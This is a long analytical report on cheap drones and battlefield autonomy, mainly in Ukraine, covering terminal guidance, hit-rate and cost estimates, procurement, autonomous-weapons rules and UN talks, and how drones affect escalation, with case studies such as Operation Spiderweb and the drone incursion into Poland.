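A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 meters in about 11 seconds. If a jammer protects a target out to that distance and the pilot marks the target from outside its range, software has to keep the drone on course for only those 11 seconds. The software doesn't have to analyze the battlefield or make decisions, which helps explain why terminal guidance was among the first kinds of autonomy to spread. Jamming over a wide area is harder to overcome because the pilot may lose contact with the drone kilometers before there is a target to lock onto.

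Armies can also beat jamming without autonomy. A fiber-optic cable keeps the pilot in control until impact, but it adds weight, can snag or break, and limits how far the drone can go. A relay drone can pass signals over a hill, though it is one more aircraft to launch and protect.

Satellite links reach much further. CEPA, a think tank that studies European security, reports that many of Ukraine's mid-range drones, including some of the cheaper models, use Starlink or a similar service as their main or backup link. This lets the pilot steer the drone into the target and see whether the strike worked. But someone else controls the satellites. Russia lost much of its access to Starlink in February 2026, and Ukraine's interceptor crews had trouble with restrictions that October.

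Jamming therefore gives armies a strong reason to want terminal guidance, but a weaker one to want weapons that choose their own targets. An army with enough cable and reliable satellites can keep a person in control, while one that loses satellite access has more to gain from autonomous software, at least for strikes beyond the reach of a cable.

### Too few good pilots

A consumer camera drone hovers when its pilot lets go of the controls, but the pilot of an FPV drone has to manage its tilt, direction and power constantly, sometimes with video that arrives two or three seconds late. A truck driving at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 meters during that delay.

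More factories can't solve this problem. According to a government figure in CEPA's article, Ukraine's industry could make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, or about 22,000 a day. That is more than twice the 9,000 drones of all kinds that Ukraine was reportedly using each day.

Terminal guidance automates the last part of the flight, which beginners find hardest. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the automated functions in half an hour to a day, though they still have to find the right target and fly the drone to it. Armies can instead train more pilots or make better use of the good ones. In Ukraine, for example, interceptor pilots work over the internet for several regions. This saves experienced pilots a lot of waiting, but it needs a reliable connection, and each pilot still flies one drone at a time.

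### Seconds to react

An interceptor flying at 300 km/h toward an oncoming jet-powered Geran flying at 450 km/h closes the distance at 208 meters per second. If the pilot first sees the Geran from 500 meters away, the two meet or pass each other 2.4 seconds later. Chasing a propeller-driven Shahed from behind, starting at the same distance, the pilot would have about 15 seconds. In the head-on case, a half-second video delay means the gap shrinks by about 100 meters before the picture reaches the pilot. Software on the interceptor avoids this delay because it doesn't have to wait for the video link.

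A faster interceptor could chase the jet from behind, and a better radar could put the interceptor on the right path earlier. Guided missiles have homed in on fast targets for decades, but at a much higher price. Navies automated their ships' last line of defense long before cheap drones appeared. Once its crew has switched it to automatic mode, the Phalanx gun can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without waiting for an order. Quick reactions help in defense, but some analysts worry that machine speed could also make a crisis escalate.

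### More drones than people can steer

Suppose 200 attack drones cross a region in two hours, and the defenders need four interceptor launches for each kill, or 800 launches to stop them all. If each flight occupies a pilot for 15 minutes, the defenders need 100 pilots, all within reach of the attackers' routes. If one person could supervise five interceptors at once, they would need 20.

Drones can attack in large numbers without coordinating with one another. Most Shaheds fly to preset coordinates, so Russia can launch hundreds in a night without anyone steering them. Coordination becomes valuable when the targets move or when the drones have to respond to one another, as when two interceptors are chasing the same Shahed while another flies past.

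### How much terminal guidance helps

In the most widely quoted measure of what autonomy adds, Bondar reports that guidance for the last part of the flight raises the success rate from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, so one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. These figures come from interviews and are worth comparing with the other available rates.

| FPV missions | Success rate | Evidence |
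|---|---|---|
| Most small, cheap drones | 10 to 15% | Operators' estimates to CSIS |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30 to 50% | Operators' estimates to CSIS |
| Jajcay's team, 2024 and 2025 | 43% of flights | One team's own records |
| Drones with last-mile guidance | 70 to 80% | Interviews by CSIS |

CSIS says this makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, but its own ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. For a highly skilled pilot, the gain would be less than threefold and could be as little as 1.4 times.

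Jajcay's records provide a rough check. Russian jamming brought down 31 percent of the team's drones, and Ukrainian jamming and interference from other drones brought down another 6 percent or so. If terminal guidance had saved all of these drones, and their warheads had failed as often as the others did, the success rate would have risen from 43 to about 73 percent. That figure is within Bondar's range, so the claim is at least possible. But 73 percent is close to the best case, because some of those drones must have lost their links before the pilot could see a target to mark.

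Hits in Bondar's study may also be imprecise, because the drones strike within what operators consider a reasonable distance. A drone will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily the thin armor at the back. Against the heavily protected tanks described earlier, which can survive 10 to 15 hits, a skilled pilot who can aim at a weak spot may do better than software that hits the middle. If the software's hits were as effective as a pilot's, a 75 percent success rate would reduce the drones needed for 15 hits from 35 to about 20, and the crews needed to launch them during the tank's approach from twelve to seven.

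ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, says its kit can recognize targets and lock onto them from 1 km away, fly up to 3 km without a link, and hit vehicles moving at up to 64 km/h. The makers of a rival system, the VGI-9, give a top target speed of 80 km/h. The makers' figures describe what a drone can do in good conditions, and don't account for failed launches, fog, or targets that have left by the time the drone arrives.

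To measure the effect of guidance properly, an army would randomly assign guided and unguided drones to the same pilots for use against similar targets. Otherwise commanders may save the guided drones for missions where they expect them to work, which would exaggerate the benefit, or for missions where everything else has failed, which would hide it.

### Navigation, interceptors and groups

Some drones can now navigate without satellites by comparing camera images with the ground they expect to pass over, or by tracking their own movement. Russian jamming defeated an older drone that Skydio, an American company, had supplied to Ukraine. After more than 30 visits to the country, Skydio had a new reconnaissance drone that could navigate by camera at altitudes of up to 300 meters, ten times the earlier limit. The company had sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine by the time Bondar's study appeared.

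This kind of navigation restores the precision that jamming had taken away. A long-range drone that uses it still flies to a place a person chose before launch, so it is no more able to choose its own target than a Shahed with a working satellite receiver.

Interceptor drones have moved further toward autonomy. On some models, software handles the final chase after the pilot has picked out the Shahed, and Ukraine has tested one that automated most of the engagement. Air defense is an easier place to start automating because a mistake in an empty night sky usually does less harm than a mistake on a road.

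Drones that coordinate with one another are rare. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. CSIS says true swarms, whose members communicate and adapt together, are at the stage of small experiments. Ukrainian units have since reportedly used coordinating software in combat, mostly with about three drones at a time.

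In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by Jack says, "What exists now is task-level autonomy," and lists tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance as examples.

### What better coordination could add

*Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, a 2026 report by Ross Allen of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tests how much defenders gain from smarter coordination. In its simulation, interceptor drones try to stop every attacker before any reaches a valuable target. A central planner first pairs interceptors with attackers. Assigning a second interceptor to the same attacker earns only a tenth as much credit as assigning the first, so the planner avoids doubling up while other attackers have no interceptor.

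The simpler version of the defense then points each interceptor at its assigned target. The more sophisticated version treats the fight as a game. It looks for flight paths that would work well even if the attackers make the best possible responses, and it can reassign targets during the flight. Both use the same standard method for the last moments before impact.

Against attackers that dodged, the simpler tactics stopped the whole swarm 94.6 percent of the time and the game-theoretic tactics 96.8 percent. Over a thousand attacks, this change in software would reduce the defense's failures from 54 to 32, which matters a great deal if each failure means losing a warship or a large power station.

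But software controls the interceptors in both versions, so the 2.2 points measure the benefit of better planning, not of replacing people. A defense flown by human pilots might do much worse than 94.6 percent. The simulated attackers also dodge without seeing the interceptors, and the interceptors are always faster than their targets, while Ukraine's often aren't faster than jets. The central planner also sees everything. Crews who told reporters that they needed better radar most would probably gain more from a clear view of the sky than from better planning.

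### What armies are buying

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half of one percent of the nearly 2 million drones it was making. In 2025, the Pentagon agreed to pay Auterion, a drone software company, about $50 million for 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine, enough for less than one percent of the 4 million drones Ukraine made that year. The real share of drones with such features was higher, because Ukrainian companies also sell guidance modules that units fit to their own drones. CEPA reports that automated targeting was becoming more common in the spring of 2026. One mid-range model, the Hornet, reportedly locks onto trucks at the end of its flight even under heavy jamming.

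Russia has put most of its money into speed and numbers. The $12 billion it reportedly plans to spend in 2027 is for jet-powered drones and loitering munitions, and at the front it has relied heavily on drones controlled through fiber-optic cable. It is also experimenting with autonomy. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and choose targets by itself, but it is unclear how often it succeeds.

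China matters mainly as a supplier. According to CSIS, its restrictions on selling drone parts and electronics to Ukraine have influenced what Ukrainian companies can build. China's own armed forces publish little about what they order. State television has shown a test in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones, but the test involved no enemy, so it is weak evidence of how such a swarm would perform under jamming and losses.

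The United States has made the largest promises. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to deter China. By the deadline it had delivered only hundreds, though it did get some weapons through the bureaucracy faster than usual.

The Drone Dominance program followed in 2025, with about $1 billion for small attack drones. The plan was to start with 30,000 at about $5,000 each and later buy 150,000 in a single round at about $2,300 each. Soldiers flew the competing drones in a first trial in February 2026, and 11 of the 25 companies qualified for orders. The program aims to buy more drones at lower prices, and human pilots fly most of them, so it is better evidence of demand for cheap precision weapons than for autonomy.

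The Pentagon has reorganized as well. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had put offensive and defensive drones under one manager. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and each service will set up its own part of it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). At the start of December, a memo was still setting deadlines for working out the details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

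The command's name can mislead, because the command is meant to bring together American drone operations in general. Bondar found that Ukrainian officials also often call any drone without a crew "autonomous". A budget with that word in its title therefore doesn't necessarily pay for machines that choose targets.

### When a guidance kit pays for itself

Guidance makes each drone more expensive. Suppose a plain drone costs $P$ and hits with probability $h_0$, and a kit costing $K$ raises that to $h_1$. The kit lowers the cost per hit if

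$$K < P\left(\frac{h_1}{h_0} - 1\right)$$

If a kit raises a $500 drone's success rate from 15 to 75 percent, it is worth up to $2,000. For a team like Jajcay's, going from 43 to 73 percent, the limit is only about $350. The Auterion kits work out at around $1,500 each, so on a $500 drone they would save money for weak pilots but not for good ones. On a $20,000 mid-range drone, an improvement from 43 to 73 percent would justify spending almost $14,000.

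Expensive drones should therefore get guidance first, and a guidance kit for ordinary FPV drones has to be very cheap. But an army that is short of pilots may be willing to pay more per hit if guidance lets each pilot make twice as many.

### Mistakes

Terminal guidance can drift from the marked vehicle to something next to it. Software that picks the target itself can make a worse mistake, and how often it does depends heavily on what else is nearby.

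If software correctly recognized 95 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flagged 5 percent of civilian ones, the share of flagged vehicles that were real targets would depend on where it was used. On a road near the front where nine in ten vehicles are military, more than 99 percent of the vehicles it flagged would be real targets. On a road outside an occupied city where one in fifty is military, only about 28 percent would be, so most of the vehicles it attacked would be civilian.

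ZIR's software can recognize civilian cars and minivans among its target types, since soldiers use them too, but a camera can identify a minivan without showing who is in it. Armies also change their camouflage and decoys, and a model that worked in spring can become unreliable by autumn, so engineers have to keep retraining the software.

Friendly fire is another risk, because Russia and Ukraine both use many Soviet-designed vehicles and build drones from the same commercial parts. An interceptor that attacked anything drone-shaped would also target many of its own side's drones. Human crews make this mistake too, as the crew of the *Gettysburg* did when they shot down an American fighter, so autonomous weapons should be compared with tired people under pressure.

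Commanders also have reason to be cautious because terminal guidance is most useful when the link has failed, and then nobody can call off the attack. While the link works, a pilot who notices a mistake can usually turn the drone away. The risk is small when the drone is 11 seconds from a target that a person has just looked at. It is greater when the drone has been searching alone for half an hour, because nobody has made a decision since the launch. In Ukrainian practice, people still decide whether to attack, and they can override the automated functions while they have a connection.

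Zagorodnyuk considers fully autonomous weapons immature but thinks this may change. States and companies are investing far more in computer vision, navigation and coordination than ever before, and the results should add to the changes that cheap precision weapons have already caused.

### American rules

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

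The directive exempts some weapons from that review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or saturation attacks, as long as they don't target people. Weapons that pursue only targets a person has selected count as semi-autonomous, so ordinary terminal guidance doesn't need the review either. The directive therefore does little to restrict most of the drones and interceptors that armies now want, and it applies only to the United States.

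Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favors updating the Pentagon's wording over replacing it. The definition matters in practice because a pilot may approve a strike on one truck or on "any truck on this road in the next hour", and it is debatable whether the second approval counts as selecting a target.

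### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols restricting particular weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They last added a protocol in 2003.

In 2026 it briefly looked as though they might agree to negotiate another. In early September the 128 states reached consensus on a document that could lead to future rules, and the Dutch government called it a breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for moving to negotiations, and nine abstained. The five that voted against were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude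 by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

Fewer states support a ban, or even binding rules, than voted for the resolution. It asked for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be voluntary. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

The decisive meeting took place in Geneva in November. A Peruvian diplomat had proposed a mandate to negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, and seven countries wanted to finish a year sooner. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that some formal sessions had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and that delegates argued over a handful of words until after four in the morning on 21 November. They gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft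 an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding until the drafting is done.

The Swiss chair called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. Both descriptions are fair, because states had previously asked the experts only for elements of an instrument and now want a draft of it, but the countries most opposed to binding rules can still block them at the end. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. Some observers now want talks outside the convention, where no single country would have a veto. Such a treaty could pass, but probably without the states that build the most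 weapons.

The argument for binding rules doesn't depend on today's drones. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that people who use autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what will be struck, or when and where. That describes a drone sent to search an area, but not one whose pilot marked a particular gun a few seconds earlier. A treaty that used the common definition of autonomous weapons, those that select and attack targets without human intervention, would not cover most of the drones in these wars.

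### Autonomy or cheap precision

In the wars since 2020, drones' effect came mostly from cheap precision rather than autonomy. People piloted most of the drones or chose their target coordinates before launch. By 2025, FPV drones had become the main cause of casualties in Ukraine, though autonomous terminal guidance was still uncommon.

Bondar's figures allow a rough estimate of the share of Ukraine's drone hits made by AI-enhanced drones in 2024. The estimate assumes that Ukraine received all 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, that 75 percent of them hit something, and that the other 1,990,000 drones hit 15 percent of the time. AI-enhanced drones would then have made about 7,500 of the 306,000 hits, or 2.5 percent. Many of the drones were for reconnaissance, so the totals are too high, but the share would change only if AI-enhanced drones were much more common among those that attacked.

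That share could grow quickly. At the same success rates, guided drones would make half of all hits once they made up one in six drones. If ordinary drones hit 43 percent of the time and guided ones 73 percent, guided drones would need to make up a little over one in three. Ukraine may be approaching one in six for some kinds of drone, but there is no public count of how many of its drones now have terminal guidance.

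The 2026 mid-range strikes on Russian supply roads are the most likely case so far of autonomy affecting a campaign. Some of those drones kept hitting moving trucks through heavy jamming, which a drone flying to preset coordinates could not do. But many had satellite links, and a pilot with a working link could have done the same. The best evidence of autonomy's effect would be the hit rates of Hornets and similar drones on days when the satellite service failed.

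## Whether cheap drones make wars likelier or larger

A government that can attack cheaply, without risking a crew, may be quicker to use force. It may also be less likely to retaliate for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a pilot. Cheap drones could therefore make clashes between states more common but each clash less dangerous. Whether they lead to more wars or fewer depends on which change is larger.

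### Why an easy attack is dangerous

Political scientists have long argued that wars are more likely when attacking is easier than defending. States that want territory are more confident of taking it, and even states that don't want any have a reason to strike first if they expect war. When one state arms for its own protection, its neighbors can't be sure it won't use the weapons against them, so they arm as well. Scholars call this last problem the security dilemma.

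Suppose two countries have 100 bombers each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 70 of the other's. Whoever strikes first then has 100 bombers against 30. Even if neither country wants a war, in a crisis each has to worry that the other is about to strike. If the bombers are in shelters and a surprise attack would destroy only five, waiting is much safer.

Drones fit this argument only in part. A first strike is most tempting if it leaves the victim unable to hit back, and hundreds of Shaheds aimed at refineries and power stations don't do that. Drones are also poor targets for a first strike, since an army can spread them among ordinary trucks and warehouses. Drone attacks on parked bombers or air defense radars are more worrying, because the victim would need those to respond.

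Blagden treats the offense-defense balance as a condition for war rather than a cause of it. Governments fight over security, territory or status, and the balance affects whether a government with such a motive expects an attack to succeed with acceptable losses. It also affects whether a government already at war tries to widen the war. If Blagden is right, cheap drones could lead an already hostile government to attack, but they wouldn't turn friendly countries into enemies.

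### A model in which the middle is worst

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe agree that war is more likely when attacking is easier, but argue that states are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage and better off when attackers have a very large one. In their model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The winner of a war takes over the loser permanently and no longer needs an army.

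If defending is much easier than attacking, a small army is enough to deter the other side, so states can keep the peace without spending much on arms. As attacking gets easier, peace lasts for a while, but each state has to spend more on deterrence, and eventually deterrence fails. The worst wars occur when neither attacking nor defending is much easier, because extra weapons then do the most to change the result. Both sides spend heavily, and campaigns tend to end in stalemate and lead to more campaigns. If attacking gets easier still, striking first matters more than having the larger army. States then spend less on arms and wars end sooner, but the outcome is still best when defending is much easier.

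The simplest version of the model has four outcomes:

| | A state would gain by attacking a peaceful neighbor | It would not |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking is easier | Both attack | Peace is possible, but each attacks if it expects the other to |
| Defending is easier | Each wants to be attacked, but attacks if the other won't | Neither attacks |

War can also be too expensive to start even if victory is certain. Let $c$ be what the war costs the winner, $v$ the value of the issues in dispute, $\mu$ the value of ruling the loser, $a$ each state's spending on arms, and $\delta$ the weight a state gives to the future, all per period and as shares of a state's resources except $\delta$, which lies between 0 and 1. Nobody attacks if

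$$c > \frac{v}{2} + \delta(\mu + a)$$

Arms spending is on the right-hand side because the winner can stop paying for an army. With $v = 0.2$, $\mu = 0.1$, $a = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.9$, a war has to cost more than 23.5 percent of the winner's resources to rule out an attack. If both sides double their arms spending, the threshold rises to 28 percent. In this model, drones could make war more tempting both by sparing the attacker's crews, which lowers $c$, and by starting an arms race, which raises $a$. Nuclear weapons make war less tempting by raising $c$ enormously.

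Bressler and colleagues urge caution about their result because governments often think attacking is easier than it is. Germany in 1941 and Iraq in 1980 expected short wars. A quick war also makes states better off only if it ends the rivalry for good, and drones have rarely made that possible. Long-range drones can wreck a refinery but can't take territory, and small drones at the front have mostly slowed conquest. The war in Ukraine looks most like the model's middle range, where both states do badly, because two countries are spending heavily on a war that neither can finish. The resemblance is loose because the model gives both states equal resources and reduces the whole war to a single balance between attack and defense.

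### Losing a machine

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. The World (2022) likewise attributes the American restraint mainly to the Global Hawk being a drone.

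But these incidents also differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran seven war games that were identical except for the aircraft shot down. The 28 players, all with military experience, were assigned to teams at random. Each team acted as an American planning cell helping an ally, the fictional Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbor Katunia. In the scenario, a Katunian missile shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was an MC-12, a small crewed plane, and that its crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

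| | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended a military recovery mission | 1, if it was easy | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Expressed anger or a wish to punish | 0 | 2 |

If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whether the aircraft was crewed or not, there is a 1 in 35 chance that they would be the same three that lost a crew. The teams that lost a drone still wanted to respond, though one agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights, and in one case a threat to use force next time.

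An MC-12 costs about $17 million and a Predator just over $4 million, so price as well as deaths could explain why the responses differed. In a survey, 158 American officers chose from five responses, ranging from doing nothing to a limited air strike. On average they chose harsher responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths don't explain the whole difference.

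Lin-Greenberg tested how a country reacts to losing a drone, not how it reacts to being hit by one. An army that launches a Shahed expects to lose it, so shooting it down is hardly a provocation. But a drone can kill people just as a piloted airstrike can, and the country it hits may retaliate. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and within a week the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

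Cheap losses can also encourage both sides to take more risks. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may make leaders readier to use force because it seems less risky. In a further game, Lin-Greenberg found that players were readier to shoot down a rival's drone than a crewed aircraft. If $N$ is the number of incidents and $p$ is the chance that each one leads to serious fighting, then

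$$\text{expected escalations} = N \times p$$

Drones could make each incident less likely to escalate and still lead to more escalations if they make incidents frequent enough. For example, 20 incidents with crewed aircraft at a 5 percent risk each would lead to one escalation on average, while 200 drone incidents at 1 percent would lead to two. Nobody has good estimates of the risk or the number of incidents. According to MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg argues in his 2025 book *The Remote Revolution* that drones have made military action more common, but that these confrontations have mostly not escalated so far. He also warns of moral hazard, since leaders who think drones are low-risk may get into more confrontations.

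### When the defense works

On 1 April 2024 an Israeli air strike on an Iranian consular building in Damascus killed two Iranian generals. On the night of 13 April, Iran attacked Israel directly from Iranian territory for the first time, launching about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles. Israel, the United States, Britain, Jordan and others shot down nearly all of them. Israel said no drones or cruise missiles reached its territory. A few ballistic missiles damaged an air base, and shrapnel badly injured a young girl.

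President Biden reportedly urged Israel's prime minister to "take the win". Israel waited until 19 April and then attacked an air defense site near Isfahan. Iran played down the damage and didn't respond. If a hundred drones had hit Israeli cities, the government would have found such a small response much harder to justify to the public. Successful interception may therefore have prevented a larger war that spring.

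The attack is an imperfect test, because Iran also seems to have wanted to limit the fight. It signaled its intentions for days, and a Shahed flying at 180 km/h needs about five and a half hours to cover 1,000 km, so the defenders had plenty of warning. American pressure may also have kept Israel's response small. Iran's leaders might even have been more willing to order the attack if they expected good defenses to keep the damage low.

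Iran attacked again on 1 October 2024, with about 200 ballistic missiles and no drones. More missiles got through than in April, and Israel responded with much heavier strikes on air defenses and missile factories. The two cases fit the idea that a country retaliates less when its defenses work better. But the restraint of April 2024 did not last, and Israel had gone to war with Iran by June 2025.

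### Why defenders attack launchers

Shooting down drones can keep a crisis small, but repeatedly using expensive missiles to do it gives the defender a reason to attack the places the drones come from. Suppose a launcher sends five drones a day for 30 days. Shooting down all 150 with air-to-air missiles at $1 million each costs $150 million. The defender would save most of that money by destroying the launcher early, if doing so cost $5 million in bombs, flying hours and risk to aircraft. With interceptor drones at $20,000 per kill, near the top of what Ukraine has been paying, shooting down all 150 costs $3 million, which is less than the cost of attacking the launcher.

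Cheap interceptors could therefore help to keep a conflict from spreading, if they stop enough drones. If they stop 90 percent of the 150 drones and each one that gets through does $5 million of damage, the defender loses $75 million and has a strong reason to attack the launcher.

Launchers and factories are usually on the enemy's territory, so attacking them can turn the defense of a ship or a border into a wider war. The American defense of Red Sea shipping, for example, grew into a bombing campaign in Yemen. Horowitz and Kahn's example, the American attacks on Iran's launch sites in 2026, is less clear. The United States was attacking Iran anyway, so the example shows how costly defense can affect the choice of targets but not how it can start a war. A Gulf state that had stayed out of the fighting would be a better test, because it would have to choose between paying for more interceptors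 and becoming a combatant.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked at least four Russian air bases with 117 small drones, according to Reuters' *Satellite imagery shows Ukraine attack destroyed and damaged Russian bombers* (2025). The service had hidden the drones in trucks and driven them close to the bases, so Russia's long-range air defenses had little chance to stop them. A drone launched from a truck 5 km away and flying at 100 km/h would reach the runway in three minutes.

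Ukraine initially said it had attacked 41 targets. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the likely losses at seven Tu-95MS bombers, four smaller Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, also counts at least one radar plane. At a guessed $2,000 each, the 117 drones would have cost $234,000, although the operation also took eighteen months to prepare. Russia builds about one strategic bomber a year, so replacing the seven Tu-95s will take at least seven years.

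Russia's response to the destruction of its Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons, looked much like the attacks it was already making, though a nuclear threat or worse might have been expected. GMF's *Caught in the Spider’s Web* reports that some Russian military bloggers called for nuclear escalation. President Putin told Trump that Russia would have to respond. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators still met in Istanbul the day after Spiderweb, as planned, and agreed to exchange prisoners. On 6 June Russia launched more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine and called this its response. It had launched 472 drones on the night before Spiderweb, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*

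Starchak attributes the restraint to the bombers' limited role in nuclear deterrence. Russia relies mainly on missiles and submarines for that, and has used its bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. By his figures, Russia had between 60 and 73 bombers, which make up 12 to 13 percent of its nuclear delivery vehicles. Losing seven therefore removed only a little over 1 percent of those vehicles, and Russia could still retaliate against a nuclear attack.

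One case can't establish Starchak's conclusion that attacking these bombers no longer carries a risk of nuclear retaliation. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and was already fighting a full-scale war with Russia. Russia might react very differently if a nuclear power destroyed the same aircraft in a crisis, or if drones damaged missile submarines in port. It might also not know whom to blame if nobody claimed responsibility, a problem Starchak raises.

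Russia had left the bombers in the open partly because its planners assumed that nobody would risk a nuclear response by attacking them. Spiderweb weakened that assumption for every country with nuclear bombers. Starchak thinks Russia may offset its losses by strengthening its missile or submarine forces without outside monitoring, since it had already suspended its participation in New START, the treaty that limited them. Such a buildup would take years, and anyone looking only for immediate retaliation could easily miss it.

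Cheap drones would be more destabilizing if they could find and destroy the mobile missile launchers that countries count on to survive a first strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) considers this possibility but notes that an attacker would have to track launchers across a large country, pass on their positions and hit them all before they moved. This would be harder than what Ukraine did, because its targets were parked at known airfields.

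### Drones over Poland

During a Russian attack on Ukraine on the night of 9 September 2025, drones entered Poland, a NATO member, over several hours. Polish officials first counted 19 and later 21, most of them from Belarus. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) reports that nobody was hurt, though debris, probably from a NATO missile, damaged a house. The drones were probably Gerberas, Russia's cheap Shahed lookalikes.

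Russia denied targeting Poland, and Belarus said jamming had sent the drones off course. Poland's foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, replied that one or two might have strayed by accident but not 19, according to Newsday. Nineteen drones are very unlikely to all stray for separate reasons, but a single jammer or false satellite signal can divert many at once, as Ukraine's spoofing has done. The number of drones makes a deliberate incursion more likely but does not prove it. One expert suggested that Russia wanted to test NATO's reaction.

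Euromaidan Press' *NATO jets shoot down Russian drones in Poland* (2025) reports that a NATO source told Reuters the Russian drone incursion into Poland looked intentional, but that the alliance wasn't treating it as an attack. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty, which a member can use when it feels threatened, rather than collective defense under Article 5. Two days later NATO announced Eastern Sentry, a mission to strengthen air defenses along its eastern border. NATO's secretary general called the incursion reckless whether or not Russia had intended it.

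NATO shot at the drones but didn't attack Russia or the sites they came from. Later that month, three Russian fighter jets spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, and NATO intercepted them without firing. Both reactions fit Lin-Greenberg's findings, since shooting down a jet would probably kill its pilot, while a drone has nobody aboard. An attacker can exploit this difference by sending cheap drones to learn how the defense reacts, then claiming they got lost. Eastern Sentry didn't stop the incursions at once, and a Russian drone entered Romania the day after NATO announced the operation.

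### Machine speed

Some analysts fear that autonomous weapons will take away the time people have so far had to choose restraint. Altmann and Sauer raised this worry in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Horowitz took it up in "When Speed Kills", which considers both faster fighting and weaker human control, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*.

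Burgess Laird argues in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that a state may strike first if it expects its enemy's autonomous weapons to win within minutes. Once fighting starts, Laird writes, it may move faster than leaders can send messages or consider a way out. If one side holds fire as a peace signal, the other side's software may treat the pause as a chance to attack. Attacks on air defenses and radars could also look like the start of an attack on the nuclear forces that depend on them.

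On the other side, Horowitz notes that militaries want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control over escalation, so they have reasons not to hand over the most dangerous decisions. Faster detection could also give leaders more time to think. He expects the risk to be greatest where a government doubts that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, and says there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the dispute.

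The best-known experiment is a war game that RAND described in 2020. The players represented China, the United States and American allies in a future conflict in which all of them had many autonomous weapons. RAND reports that the speed of these systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organization, gives an account of the moves:

1. On the advice of its AI, China blockaded a single Japanese port with one destroyer. The American players couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed.
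2. China began submarine attacks on shipping and sank a Japanese cargo ship with no crew.
3. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
4. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew on board, causing the first deaths.
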